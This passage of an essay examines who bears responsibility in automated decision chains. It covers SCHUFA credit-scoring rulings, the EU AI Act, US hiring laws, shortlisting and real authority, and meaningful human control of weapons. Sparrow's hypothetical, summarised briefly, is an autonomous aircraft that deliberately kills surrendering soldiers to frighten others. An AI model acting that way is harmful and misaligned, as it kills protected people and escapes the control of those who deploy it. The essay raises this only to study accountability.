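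Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg were much stricter and required specific proof that a score had determined a particular refusal. Gesetze Bayern's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) gives the reasoning of one appeal court in a Nuremberg case. The judges put the burden of proof on the applicant and saw no reason to make the agency help, since it can't see how the bank makes its decisions either.

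Bamberg's own appeal court took the strict view in January 2026, in a different case, from Würzburg. In OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the judges announced that they intended to dismiss the appeal. In their view, a score counts as a decision only if it takes effect without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. This resembles Hart and Honoré's view of intervening acts. The claimant only vaguely suspected that he had missed out on a flat because of a score, and the judges pointed out that a landlord may have had a higher offer.

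On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, lowered the burden of proof. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a man who asked SCHUFA to explain his scores. SCHUFA had answered enquiries from the same bank with estimates of his probability of paying that varied between 2.13 and 22.43 per cent, and its letter didn't explain why they differed.

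The judges held that calculating a score is itself a decision, even before SCHUFA sends it to anyone. But the score affects a person significantly only if a business then relies on it heavily. To establish that reliance, the applicant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that a refusal or other adverse decision about a contract came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that. SCHUFA can't do this just by pointing out that banking law requires banks to assess borrowers themselves, because that duty doesn't show how much weight the score had in practice.

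The fact that a refusal came after a score is weak evidence that the score caused it. If a bank requests a score for every applicant, every refusal will follow a score, including refusals that the score did not influence. The presumption that the score decided the outcome makes more sense as a rule about who should have to find out whether it did. SCHUFA can require banks to report how they use its scores as a condition of buying them, but a rejected applicant has no such bargaining power.

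The court set aside the judgment in the man's favour, partly because it was worded too vaguely, and sent the case back to Dresden. If he can show that scores affected him, SCHUFA will have to explain its criteria and weights and account for the discrepancies, but it won't have to hand over the formula.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on how much explanation a person can demand of an automated credit check (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after such a check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the agency had used her data, but not a complex formula or a description of every step. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

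Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption because banks and SCHUFA had long sent rejected applicants back and forth. But she objects that people can now see how their score was calculated only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it. This is a serious drawback, since the point of checking a score in advance is to correct it while that can still help.

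### When the buyer's conduct settles what the seller did

A week after the 2023 ruling, the legal scholar Nathan Genicot welcomed the result in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) but pointed out a related problem, that the same score may or may not be a decision depending on the buyer. Suppose SCHUFA sends OQ's score to two banks. One refuses everybody below 90 per cent, while the other treats the score as one factor among several. SCHUFA does the same thing both times, yet under the Court's test it makes a decision about her only in its dealings with the first bank.

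This is coherent. A man who leaves his dog's lead untied has done the same thing whether or not the dog bites someone, but he has a bite to answer for only if it does. Genicot's practical complaint is harder to answer. The GDPR requires a company to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, and an agency may not know at that point who will buy the score, since landlords, employers and insurers may use it as well as lenders.

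The Federal Court of Justice has shifted this difficulty to the question of whether a score affects someone significantly. In Germany a score is now always a decision, but its effect still depends on the buyer. SCHUFA says it calculates one basic score only for the person's own information and never sends it to third parties. If that is true, the man in Pfitzer's account cannot demand an explanation of that score.

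An agency could also require each bank to declare whether it uses the score as a cut-off, or forbid that use in the contract. This seems workable for banks that buy thousands of scores, but a private landlord who asks for one score may not know how he will use it until he meets the tenant.

Genicot suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions. The obvious objection is that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, so his proposal would extend the prohibition to scores that nobody ever relied on. But he compares it with a US law that makes agencies disclose scores and the main factors behind them, however the scores are used. The EU could similarly require an explanation of every score and apply the prohibition only to scores that settle the outcome. This is probably the best reply, because an explanation is useful to the applicant whether or not the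 score settles the outcome, and requiring one is much less restrictive than a ban.

Germany has since passed a new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. It is meant to supply the national authorisation that Article 22 allows. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported that aim but complained that the draft would ban the use of address data without exception and still leave companies uncertain about the law.

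### Preparatory tasks in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, passed in 2024, contains an exemption similar to SCHUFA's argument that it only prepares decisions. The Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or filter job applications. But Article 6(3) exempts such a system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision-making".

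A system can qualify in four ways. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a person's completed work, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, or perform "a preparatory task to an assessment". The last would be a large loophole if a score counted as preparation. But under the same article, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means evaluating things like their reliability or economic situation by automated means, as credit scoring does.

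The Act also mostly avoids Genicot's problem, because the exemption depends on what the supplier intends the system to do, so a supplier can classify its product before selling it. But buyers don't always use products as intended. An employer might buy a tool meant only to tidy up CVs and then reject everyone whose CV it fails to read.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

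So the legislators took seriously the worry that approval may be a formality. Yet Article 14, like the Pentagon's directive, sets no minimum review time per case and doesn't require anyone to count how often overseers disagree with the system. The article's duties were due to apply to hiring and lending from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

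### "Substantial factor" and other American tests

Colorado's AI act of 2024 covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It defined "substantial factor" broadly, to include any AI output that assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". A system's recommendations could meet this test even if the reviewer rejected half of them.

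The definition never took effect. The state first delayed the act to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, whose test is whether the output materially influences the decision. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027.

California's privacy regulator focuses on the human reviewer instead. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which they define as using the output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules came into force in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it.

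Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on hiring software whose scores or recommendations substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, software meets this standard when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses outside software to help hire shelf stackers in Hamburg, Denver, Los Angeles and New York. Small changes in how it uses the software would move the chain across each line.

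| Test | Outside | Inside |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Recruiters read every application and often interview people whom the software graded "low" | Recruiters reject almost everyone graded "low" |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The software copies job histories from CVs into a standard form | The software also grades applicants on reliability |
| Colorado's 2024 definition | The recruiter sees the grade only after her decision is final | She sees the grade first, and it could change her mind |
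| California's privacy rules | A trained recruiter weighs the grade against the application and can overrule it | A clerk confirms rejections in batches without opening the applications |
| New York City's hiring rules | The grade counts for 30 per cent and an interview for 70 | The grade counts for 40 per cent, a practical test for 30 and an interview for 30 |

Article 14, by contrast, applies only to high-risk systems. The supplier of software that grades job applicants could comply by showing recruiters the reasons for each grade and giving them a button to reverse it. A screen with only the grade and a "confirm" button would probably not comply.

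The tests differ most on a recruiter who resembles the minister. Suppose she reads every application carefully, has full authority to overrule the software, and agrees with it 99 times in 100. California's rules don't cover the chain, because she is involved in this way. Colorado's 2024 definition would have covered the software, because the software could have changed her mind. Article 22 is less clear. A court would probably find that the vendor had decided if it looked only at how often rejections follow low grades, but it might well find that the recruiter had decided if it asked what she would have done without the grades.

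## The view that search and ranking matter most

A recruiter who reads carefully and has full authority to overrule the software can still consider only the applications that reach her. Some people therefore put the most moral weight on the person or system that finds and sorts the cases, because those stages determine the options everyone later chooses from.

*Shortlisting* (2026) illustrates this view with a formal model of group decisions. A group of shortlisters picks a set of options, S, and the voters then choose only from S. A voter who approves of the options in some set A can express that approval only for options in both A and S. If none of her favourites is in S, no vote she casts can help them.

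### Keeping matters off the agenda

Political scientists argued about a similar problem in the early 1960s. Robert Dahl had studied who pushed proposals through against opposition in New Haven and who blocked them. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method covers only disputes that reach a decision. People also have power if they can keep a matter from coming up, and when they succeed, there is no decision for a researcher to study.

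Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a citizens' commission that never vetoed a proposal from New Haven's mayor. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the mayor might have avoided proposing anything the commission would fight. The record would look the same either way. A log of a recruiter's approvals has the same defect. If she accepts everyone on a shortlist, the log can't show whether she would have preferred somebody who wasn't on it.

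A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, addressed the objection that nobody can observe a non-event. They replied that a researcher can observe unspoken grievances and the customs that keep them unspoken. In one small rural town, school administrators kept their complaints to themselves because they knew the leaders' values and the tradition of settling everything unanimously. Two sociologists studying the town found the complaints anyway. The evidence should be easier to get with a ranking program, since the rejected applications may still be available on a server.

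The comparison isn't exact. By Bachrach and Baratz's definition, a power relationship requires someone to comply for fear of a penalty, and applicants face no such threat from a CV filter. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, also criticised them for failing to separate covert control from the general effect of a community's values and procedures. That distinction matters for software, because one employer might secretly set its filter to drop graduates of a particular college, while another might never notice that its filter drops people who wrote "bookkeeping" where the posting said "accounts". The applicants lose their chance in both cases, but the employer that did it on purpose is much more to blame.

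Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) apply the idea to research in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*. An AI system that controls which hypotheses or evidence a scientist sees can shape her decision without having any right to approve it. They distinguish this influence from formal authority, a distinction economists had already modelled.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, wanted to explain why people with the right to decide so often leave the decision to somebody else. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In their model, a principal, such as a chief executive, has formal authority over an agent, such as a division manager. Together they can carry out one project or none. It works like this:

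1. At first all the projects look alike. Each party knows that at least one would be very bad for them, so neither would pick blindly.
2. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and raising either probability takes effort.
3. If the agent succeeds, he proposes the project that suits him best.
4. If the principal has succeeded too, she ignores his proposal and picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her.
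5. If she has learned nothing, she accepts his proposal. On average it is worth α*B* to her, where α is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how well his favourite serves her interests. This is better than doing nothing.

Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. Suppose *B* is 100, α is 0.6, and she finds out the values 20 per cent of the time and he does 90 per cent of the time. She then makes her own choice in 20 cases out of 100 and accepts his in 72. In the other 8, neither knows enough to act. Her expected gain is 63.2, of which 43.2 comes from proposals she accepts because she has no better information. She has formal authority in every case, but he has real authority in 72 of the 92 cases where at least one of them knows enough to act.

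She need not be lazy to behave this way, because she has less reason to check as his advice improves. If she knew nothing herself, his proposals would bring her 54 on average, so finding out the values for certain would gain her another 46. If α rose to 0.9, his proposals would bring her 81 and finding out would gain her only 19. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also reduce her reason to check, because a principal with many subordinates has less time for each, and a long investigation does more harm when the decision can't wait. An officer with four minutes per target faces both overload and urgency.

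They also see a benefit in overload, because a subordinate who expects his boss to leave him alone has more reason to look for good projects. A busy boss may therefore do better than one with time to interfere. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, changed the model so that an AI system investigates for the principal while a human employee also investigates. One of their examples is a program that filters job applicants. In this version the effect works against the principal, because the employee makes less effort as the AI improves, even when she has the final say.

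In one simple version, the AI's choice is worth half as much to the recruiter as her own favourite. If she has the final say and the AI's chance of finding an answer rises from 40 to 80 per cent, her own chance falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If the AI has the final say, the same rise reduces her chance from 60 to 20 per cent. Athey and colleagues conclude from their model of incentives that an employer may sometimes do better with a less reliable system, because its staff would work harder, but they offer no measurements of real recruiters.

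Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to tell who has real authority is to see whom people try to win over. By that measure, résumé filters have gained some authority. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2025 study, describes applicants using language models to write résumés that employers then grade with similar models.

A shortlist restricts a reviewer more than the agent restricts the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the principal investigates successfully, she learns about every project, including those the agent didn't propose. But a recruiter who studies a shortlist more carefully learns more only about the people on it.

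### What reviewing a shortlist can correct

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are qualified. An AI filter forwards 100 people, 80 of them qualified, to a reviewer who judges 90 per cent of cases correctly.

| | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 900 |
| Reach the reviewer | 80 | 20 |
| Pass the review | 72 | 2 |

The reviewer removes 18 of the 20 unqualified people on the shortlist and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 qualified ones. A perfect reviewer would keep those 8, but could not restore the 20 qualified people whose applications never reached the reviewer. Reviewing a shortlist can catch people who were wrongly included, but not those who were wrongly left out.

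Her results would look excellent to her employer. Of the 74 people she passes, 97 per cent are qualified, compared with 80 per cent of the 100 people the filter forwarded to her. But that figure doesn't measure how many qualified people the filter left out. If 300 of the applicants had been qualified and the filter had forwarded the same 100 people, she would have passed the same 74, but the filter would have left out 220 qualified people instead of 20.

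*Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) defines the figure the employer needs as the share of qualified candidates the screening system rejects, which is 20 per cent here. Calculating it requires knowing how many qualified people applied, which the shortlist doesn't show. Employers are also unlikely to learn it by accident, because good applicants the system rejects go to work somewhere else, whereas unqualified people who get through will probably struggle in the interview or on the job.

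This gives employers a reason to make their filters too strict. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) points out that strict keyword matching lets through fewer unqualified people but rejects more qualified ones, and the wrongful rejections go unrecorded. An employer that judges the filter by its shortlists will see only the improvement. The omissions can also persist because, as Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues explain in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), hiring decisions produce data for later rounds. If a vendor retrains the filter on recruiters' verdicts, those verdicts won't include the 20 missing people.

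If 100 qualified people apply for five vacancies and a filter removes 20 of them before a reviewer sees the applications, the employer still has plenty of choice and will still hire five people. Assuming every qualified person who reaches the reviewer has the same chance, the filter raises the chances of 80 people from 5 per cent to 6.25 per cent and cuts those of the other 20 to zero. Losing a 5 per cent chance once is a small harm, but it becomes serious if the same people lose it at every employer.

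### When inclusion does the harm

Now suppose the 1,000 cases are buildings and 100 of them are military. Software lists 100 buildings as targets, of which 80 are military and 20 are civilian. An officer who judges 90 per cent of cases correctly removes 18 of the civilian buildings, so 2 remain on the list. The 20 military buildings that the software missed are not hit, but hitting a civilian building is the graver error. How much weight search carries therefore depends on which error does more harm. With the same numbers, a reviewer can prevent most of the worst errors in targeting but none of them in hiring.

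The officer can in principle prevent these errors, but 90 per cent accuracy doesn't guarantee that she will. At that rate she makes ten mistakes in 100 buildings, and all ten could be civilian buildings that she leaves on the list. This is quite likely if the software picked those buildings because they look like barracks and she has only the same images. To catch the software's errors, she needs time to think and either information it didn't use or a better understanding of the information it did use. Without these, she is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal.

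Search also affects how many strikes there are. An employer with five vacancies hires five people however many the software finds, but an army with more targets may attack more of them. If the software listed 500 buildings with the same accuracy, the officer would let 10 civilian buildings through instead of 2, even if she stayed as accurate with five times the work. Anyone assessing later evidence on AI-generated target lists will have to distinguish the harm caused by less accurate lists from the harm caused by longer ones.

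Some searches in targeting are meant to protect people. Before a strike, analysts may look for hospitals, shelters and families nearby. If they miss a family, the officer receives a file that describes the building as empty, and she can't correct the mistake by reading the file more carefully. The harm comes from wrongful exclusion, as it does in hiring. Lending has the opposite exception, since a bank's list of suspected fraudsters harms people who are wrongly included. So we have to ask what each list is for, even within a single chain.

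### Human searchers miss people too

Every search leaves somebody out, whether a person or an AI does it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. A recruiter who reads only the first 200 applications to arrive will see about 20 of the qualified applicants and miss the other 80. A filter that wrongly excludes only 20 is a great improvement.

Human searches can be just as hard to inspect. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes a process in which one analyst handles each vacancy, interprets the employer's requirements, searches the agency's platform by keyword and draws up the shortlist. The auditors found no documentation of how analysts chose keywords and no record of why they included or left out particular people. The agency also did not systematically track what happened after it sent the shortlist. A job seeker whose wording didn't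 match the analyst's keywords could miss the shortlist without any AI making the decision.

Lazar (2024) observes in *Automatic Authorities* that computational tools create options as well as remove them. A program that finds a suitable past applicant whom no recruiter remembered widens the employer's choice.

All this shows that AI search isn't objectionable simply because it hides some people. But search may still carry great moral weight, because the analyst in Barcelona has that same power to hide people. The substitution test depends on whether AI leaves out more people than a human searcher would, or different ones.

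One likely difference is that a program can repeat the same mistake at many employers. Suppose ten employers each miss one qualified applicant in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss a particular qualified applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use the same program and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, the chance is one in five. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between, since human recruiters share prejudices too and employers set up the same software differently.

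There is some evidence that rejections cluster on the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. This doesn't establish that those people were qualified, or that human recruiters would have spread their rejections more widely. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), one job seeker suspects that a human reader would forgive a badly formatted CV, while AI would "only go by certain rules, certain keywords". That is plausible, but it is one person's impression and not a measured comparison of human and AI screening.

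### Reading the whole list

A ranking does not have to exclude anyone. If a committee reads all 300 applications with equal care, the order affects only which ones it reads first.

A Dutch platform for academic jobs offers a tool designed on this principle. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) explain that the tool suggests an order for reading CVs and leaves every decision to the committee. They think this is better than the usual alphabetical or arrival order, which may leave strong candidates until last, when readers are tired.

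The researchers tested the tool on 300 CVs written by a language model, half of them relevant to the job. After the tool had some training on labelled examples, a committee following its order would find 95 per cent of the relevant candidates in the first 49 per cent of the pile. In an arbitrary order, the committee would have to read 95 per cent of the pile. The researchers then found that the language model had written longer CVs for the stronger candidates, so sorting by length alone put the best group on top. When they generated a new set with a common length limit, the figure was 48 per cent, so the tool wasn't just measuring length. But real applications may be harder to sort, and the relevant share will rarely be half.

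The ranking saves reading time only if the committee stops before the end of the list. If it stops after reaching 95 per cent of the relevant candidates, 7 of the 150 relevant candidates remain unread. The ranking then acts as a filter, excluding everyone below the stopping point. An employer that buys a ranking tool to save time presumably expects its staff to stop before the end.

The objection holds for a committee that reads everything. Even then, the ranking can still matter through the scores, which the Dutch tool displays beside the CVs. The tool also prompts a second look when a reader's label strongly disagrees with the score. This might correct a careless reader's mistake or sway someone who had read carefully, and in both cases the tool influences the judgment of a case that somebody has read.

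### Sampling the discarded cases

An employer that can't read everything could still have someone read a random sample of the applications the filter discarded. In the shortlist example, the filter discarded 900 applications, 20 of them from qualified people. A sample of 100 would contain about two of those 20 on average, with a 9 per cent chance of containing none.

The reader's mistakes are a bigger problem. With 90 per cent accuracy, she would probably recognise both qualified people, but she would also wrongly pass about 10 of the 98 unqualified ones. She would report 12 good applicants in a sample of 100, and her employer might conclude that the filter had rejected more than 100 qualified people when it had rejected 20. A second reader whose mistakes were unrelated to hers could check the 12 and reduce the number wrongly passed from ten to about one. Mixing applications from the shortlist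 into the sample would also help, because neither reader would know which ones the filter had rejected.

Reading a random sample of discarded applications is more useful for estimating how many good candidates the filter loses than for recovering them. Reading 100 discards finds about two of these people and misses the other 18, unless the employer uses what it learns to fix the filter. Applications just below the cut-off should contain more good candidates, but reading only those would miss someone who scored very low because the software badly misread her CV. An employer would do best to read some applications from just below the cut-off and some chosen at random.

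In simulations, Mohammadi and colleagues tested a button that suggested the CVs the model was least certain about, so that the committee could label them and improve the ranking. Of these CVs, 82 per cent were irrelevant. With 120 labels, the committee had to read 82 per cent of the pile to find 95 per cent of the relevant candidates, compared with 69 per cent if it labelled CVs at random and 65 per cent if it labelled none, because it was reading CVs it would otherwise have skipped. But this was the only strategy that never dropped a relevant CV, whereas random labelling missed 3 to 4 per cent of them. The extra reading may well be worth it if wrongful exclusion is the error that matters.

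Reviewing a sample of rejected applications checks the ranking but not the search, because people who never saw the advert did not apply. To check the search, an employer could have somebody look for candidates separately and compare the results. Suppose the software finds 80 good candidates and a separate search finds 50, of whom 40 are also among the software's 80. The software found four-fifths of the people in the separate search, which suggests that its 80 are about four-fifths of all the good candidates and that it missed about 20. This estimate of the number missed will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same people, as they probably would if they used the same job sites.

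An army that rechecked a sample of the buildings its targeting software had rejected would mainly find more targets. It would protect civilians better by sending someone, or at least another sensor, to recheck a sample of the places where its analysts had found nobody.

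## The view that responsibility lies with whoever sets up the chain

Some people put the moral weight on specification, the stage at which the chain is set up. In an army, for example, someone has to decide how old the data may be, how confident the software must be before it lists a building, and how many minutes an officer gets for each file. The army will recheck places where its analysts found nobody only if someone orders and pays for the check. They think these choices determine how well a person or a machine can do the later stages, so it matters less which of those stages the organisation has handed to AI.

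One argument for this view is that a single setting can affect many people. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who score below 600, and 400 of this year's applicants score between 600 and 619. A manager who raises the cut-off to 620 refuses all 400 without reading their applications. A loan officer who decides 20 cases a day would have to refuse every applicant for a month to turn down as many.

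### Tracking and tracing

Governments and campaigners often say that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but disagree on what that means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions a system must meet to be under such control. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who can't leave the house to help an injured neighbour sees the reason to go but can't act on it. A brainwashed person may act on reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's.

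The first condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. If those facts were different in a way that mattered, the outcome would be different too. Past good results don't show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

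*Tracing*, the other condition, requires at least one person who helped design or use the system to know what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be the last person to act. For example, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if he was unable to brake in time, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

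The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. A weapon's programmers might know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody in this case meets the condition, although everyone means well and somebody knows each of the relevant facts.

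A bank could apply both conditions to its own lending. Suppose it wants to refuse people who probably can't repay, and uses software to find them. To test tracking, its staff could take real applications, change one fact at a time and run them again. If an applicant paid off a large debt last week, her score should rise, but it won't if the software relies on a credit file that is two months old. If changing only her postcode lowers her score, the software is using a fact that the bank may not regard as a reason to refuse anyone.

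To test tracing, the bank would have to ask who knows what. Perhaps an engineer at the software company knows that the scores are unreliable for recent immigrants, who have little credit history, but considers lending policy the bank's business. The bank's head of lending expects to answer for refusals but believes the scores are equally reliable for everyone. One conversation between them could fix this. The head of lending could then send recent immigrants to a loan officer, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest keeping self-driving cars in separate lanes if they can't cope with cyclists. If she kept refusing these applicants automatically, she would be doing it knowingly.

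Meeting both conditions doesn't make a chain good. A commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack because they know it can't comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it. A bank that sets out to exclude immigrants and succeeds also has meaningful control over its lending software. The conditions also don't limit how many cases one person may answer for. A manager who understands a lender's software could satisfy the tracing condition for a million refusals without considering any applicant individually. Asaro would presumably find this unacceptable if the decisions were about killing.

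### Control across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, argues that militaries already spread control over many people. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the civilian harm, the recommended bombs and where they should hit. The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the compound, and the computer suggests when to release them. The pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bombs to the target.

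The pilot never sees the target, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. If the coordinates were those of a school, the pilot would probably not find out until after the strike. People don't generally call an F-16 an autonomous weapon, yet very little of the meaningful control over the strike is in the cockpit.

Ekelhof finds the control elsewhere. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, goes through the six phases of NATO's process:

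1. The commander turns political guidance into military objectives and limits, including limits on civilian harm.
2. Staff study the enemy, propose targets, check the intelligence and the law, and put the targets in order of priority.
3. Specialists match each target with a weapon or another means, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
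5. The units plan and carry out their missions.
6. Staff assess the results, which may change the objectives.

By the time the F-16 pilot enters, in the fifth phase, other people have made most of the decisions that determine who dies, some of them before anyone had chosen a weapon. According to one estimate Ekelhof heard at the Pentagon, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. She compares studying only the use of weapons to assembling a jigsaw while looking at one corner through a straw. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) finds that the organisational and human side of targeting still gets far less attention than the technology.

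This is good evidence against looking only at the final act, but it doesn't show that specification determines everything else. An analyst can mistake a clinic for a barracks even with excellent guidance. Ekelhof also quotes a US Air Force warning that staff caught up in daily routine can lose sight of the objectives and slide into "blind target servicing". The first phase can't carry all the moral weight, because a commander can set up a chain well and still lose control of it.

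If control lies in the planning, an army might not need a person at the end of the chain, which many supporters of this view may not want. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that armies could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if they followed steps similar to NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapons. *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by the NATO-accredited research centre JAPCC, goes further. It calls for commanders, lawyers and politicians to become comfortable with "limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement" in lethal force, under the right policies.

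Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that planning can in principle provide enough control, but doubt that following today's procedures would. A commander would need to know whether the weapon could obey the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. If she doesn't know these things, her approval of the plan is no better than a rushed officer's approval of a strike.

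### Machines that nobody can predict

This view is attractive partly because it offers someone to hold responsible when a machine does something nobody expected. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts with ordinary objects such as a candle. If a man burns his house down with one, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. People know what a candle is supposed to do, and this knowledge gives the user control over it. The behaviour of a machine that keeps learning after it is sold is not fixed in this way.

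Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since installation. Matthias thinks it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they can't control, and that nobody has enough control over such machines. He doesn't expect society to give them up, so he concludes that society faces a responsibility gap.

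Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps to frighten others or to avoid having to guard prisoners. If nobody can justly be held responsible for their deaths, he argues, it was wrong to use the weapon in the first place. He thinks armies owe it to their enemies to have someone take responsibility for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who did it and why. Without such a person, prosecuting war crimes would also be pointless.

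People who stress specification can reply with another of Matthias's examples, software that looks for lung cancer where no pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Matthias says that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm, since he did the best he could. But somebody decided how many false alarms to accept for each cancer the software caught. That person can explain why there are so many, and should have to, even if they may be unable to explain why a particular patient got one.

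Unpredictability isn't much of an excuse for someone who chose it. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, even though she couldn't have foreseen it. But she knows the odds, whereas a commander may not know how often a weapon will attack people who are surrendering. A commander who could have found out and didn't bother is responsible for that failure. If no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed the danger, the deaths may be an accident for which nobody is to blame.

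Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, so the size of the gap depends largely on how well armies test their weapons. This emphasis on testing seems right to me only if a weapon can be usefully tested, and nobody should release one that can't be.

### Other replies to the gap

Several philosophers deny that the gap exists, for different reasons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem because it distributes responsibility among people at different levels. A general doesn't control every soldier's choices either, but she is responsible for the orders, training and limits she gave them. The comparison shows that people can be responsible for agents they can't fully predict, though it is imperfect because an army can also court-martial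 a soldier, unlike a weapon.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the weapon Sparrow describes is incoherent. Sparrow needs the machine to be independent enough to relieve its makers of responsibility, but not so independent that it becomes responsible itself. This raises the question of whether anything could meet both conditions. A defender of Sparrow might answer that a young child does, but we don't usually excuse a parent who gives a child a loaded gun.

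Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of high office. This would give victims' relatives a person to confront and the army a reason to be careful. The arrangement would provide accountability, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, and the volunteer might have no more control over the machine than anyone else. She could become a voluntary "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

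### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought it too crude to blame whoever was at the top, or everyone collectively. He wanted to judge each official by what they did and knew.

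In the problem of many hands, several people may have had enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it, but each can blame the others. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control. The problem can arise without a machine that learns, but AI adds more people to blame, including those who collected the data, trained the model, sold it and chose its settings.

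The two problems need different remedies. More testing may close a responsibility gap, because somebody can then learn what the machine is likely to do. It won't help with the problem of many hands if ten people read the results and each assumes another will act on them.

### Rules, examples and goals

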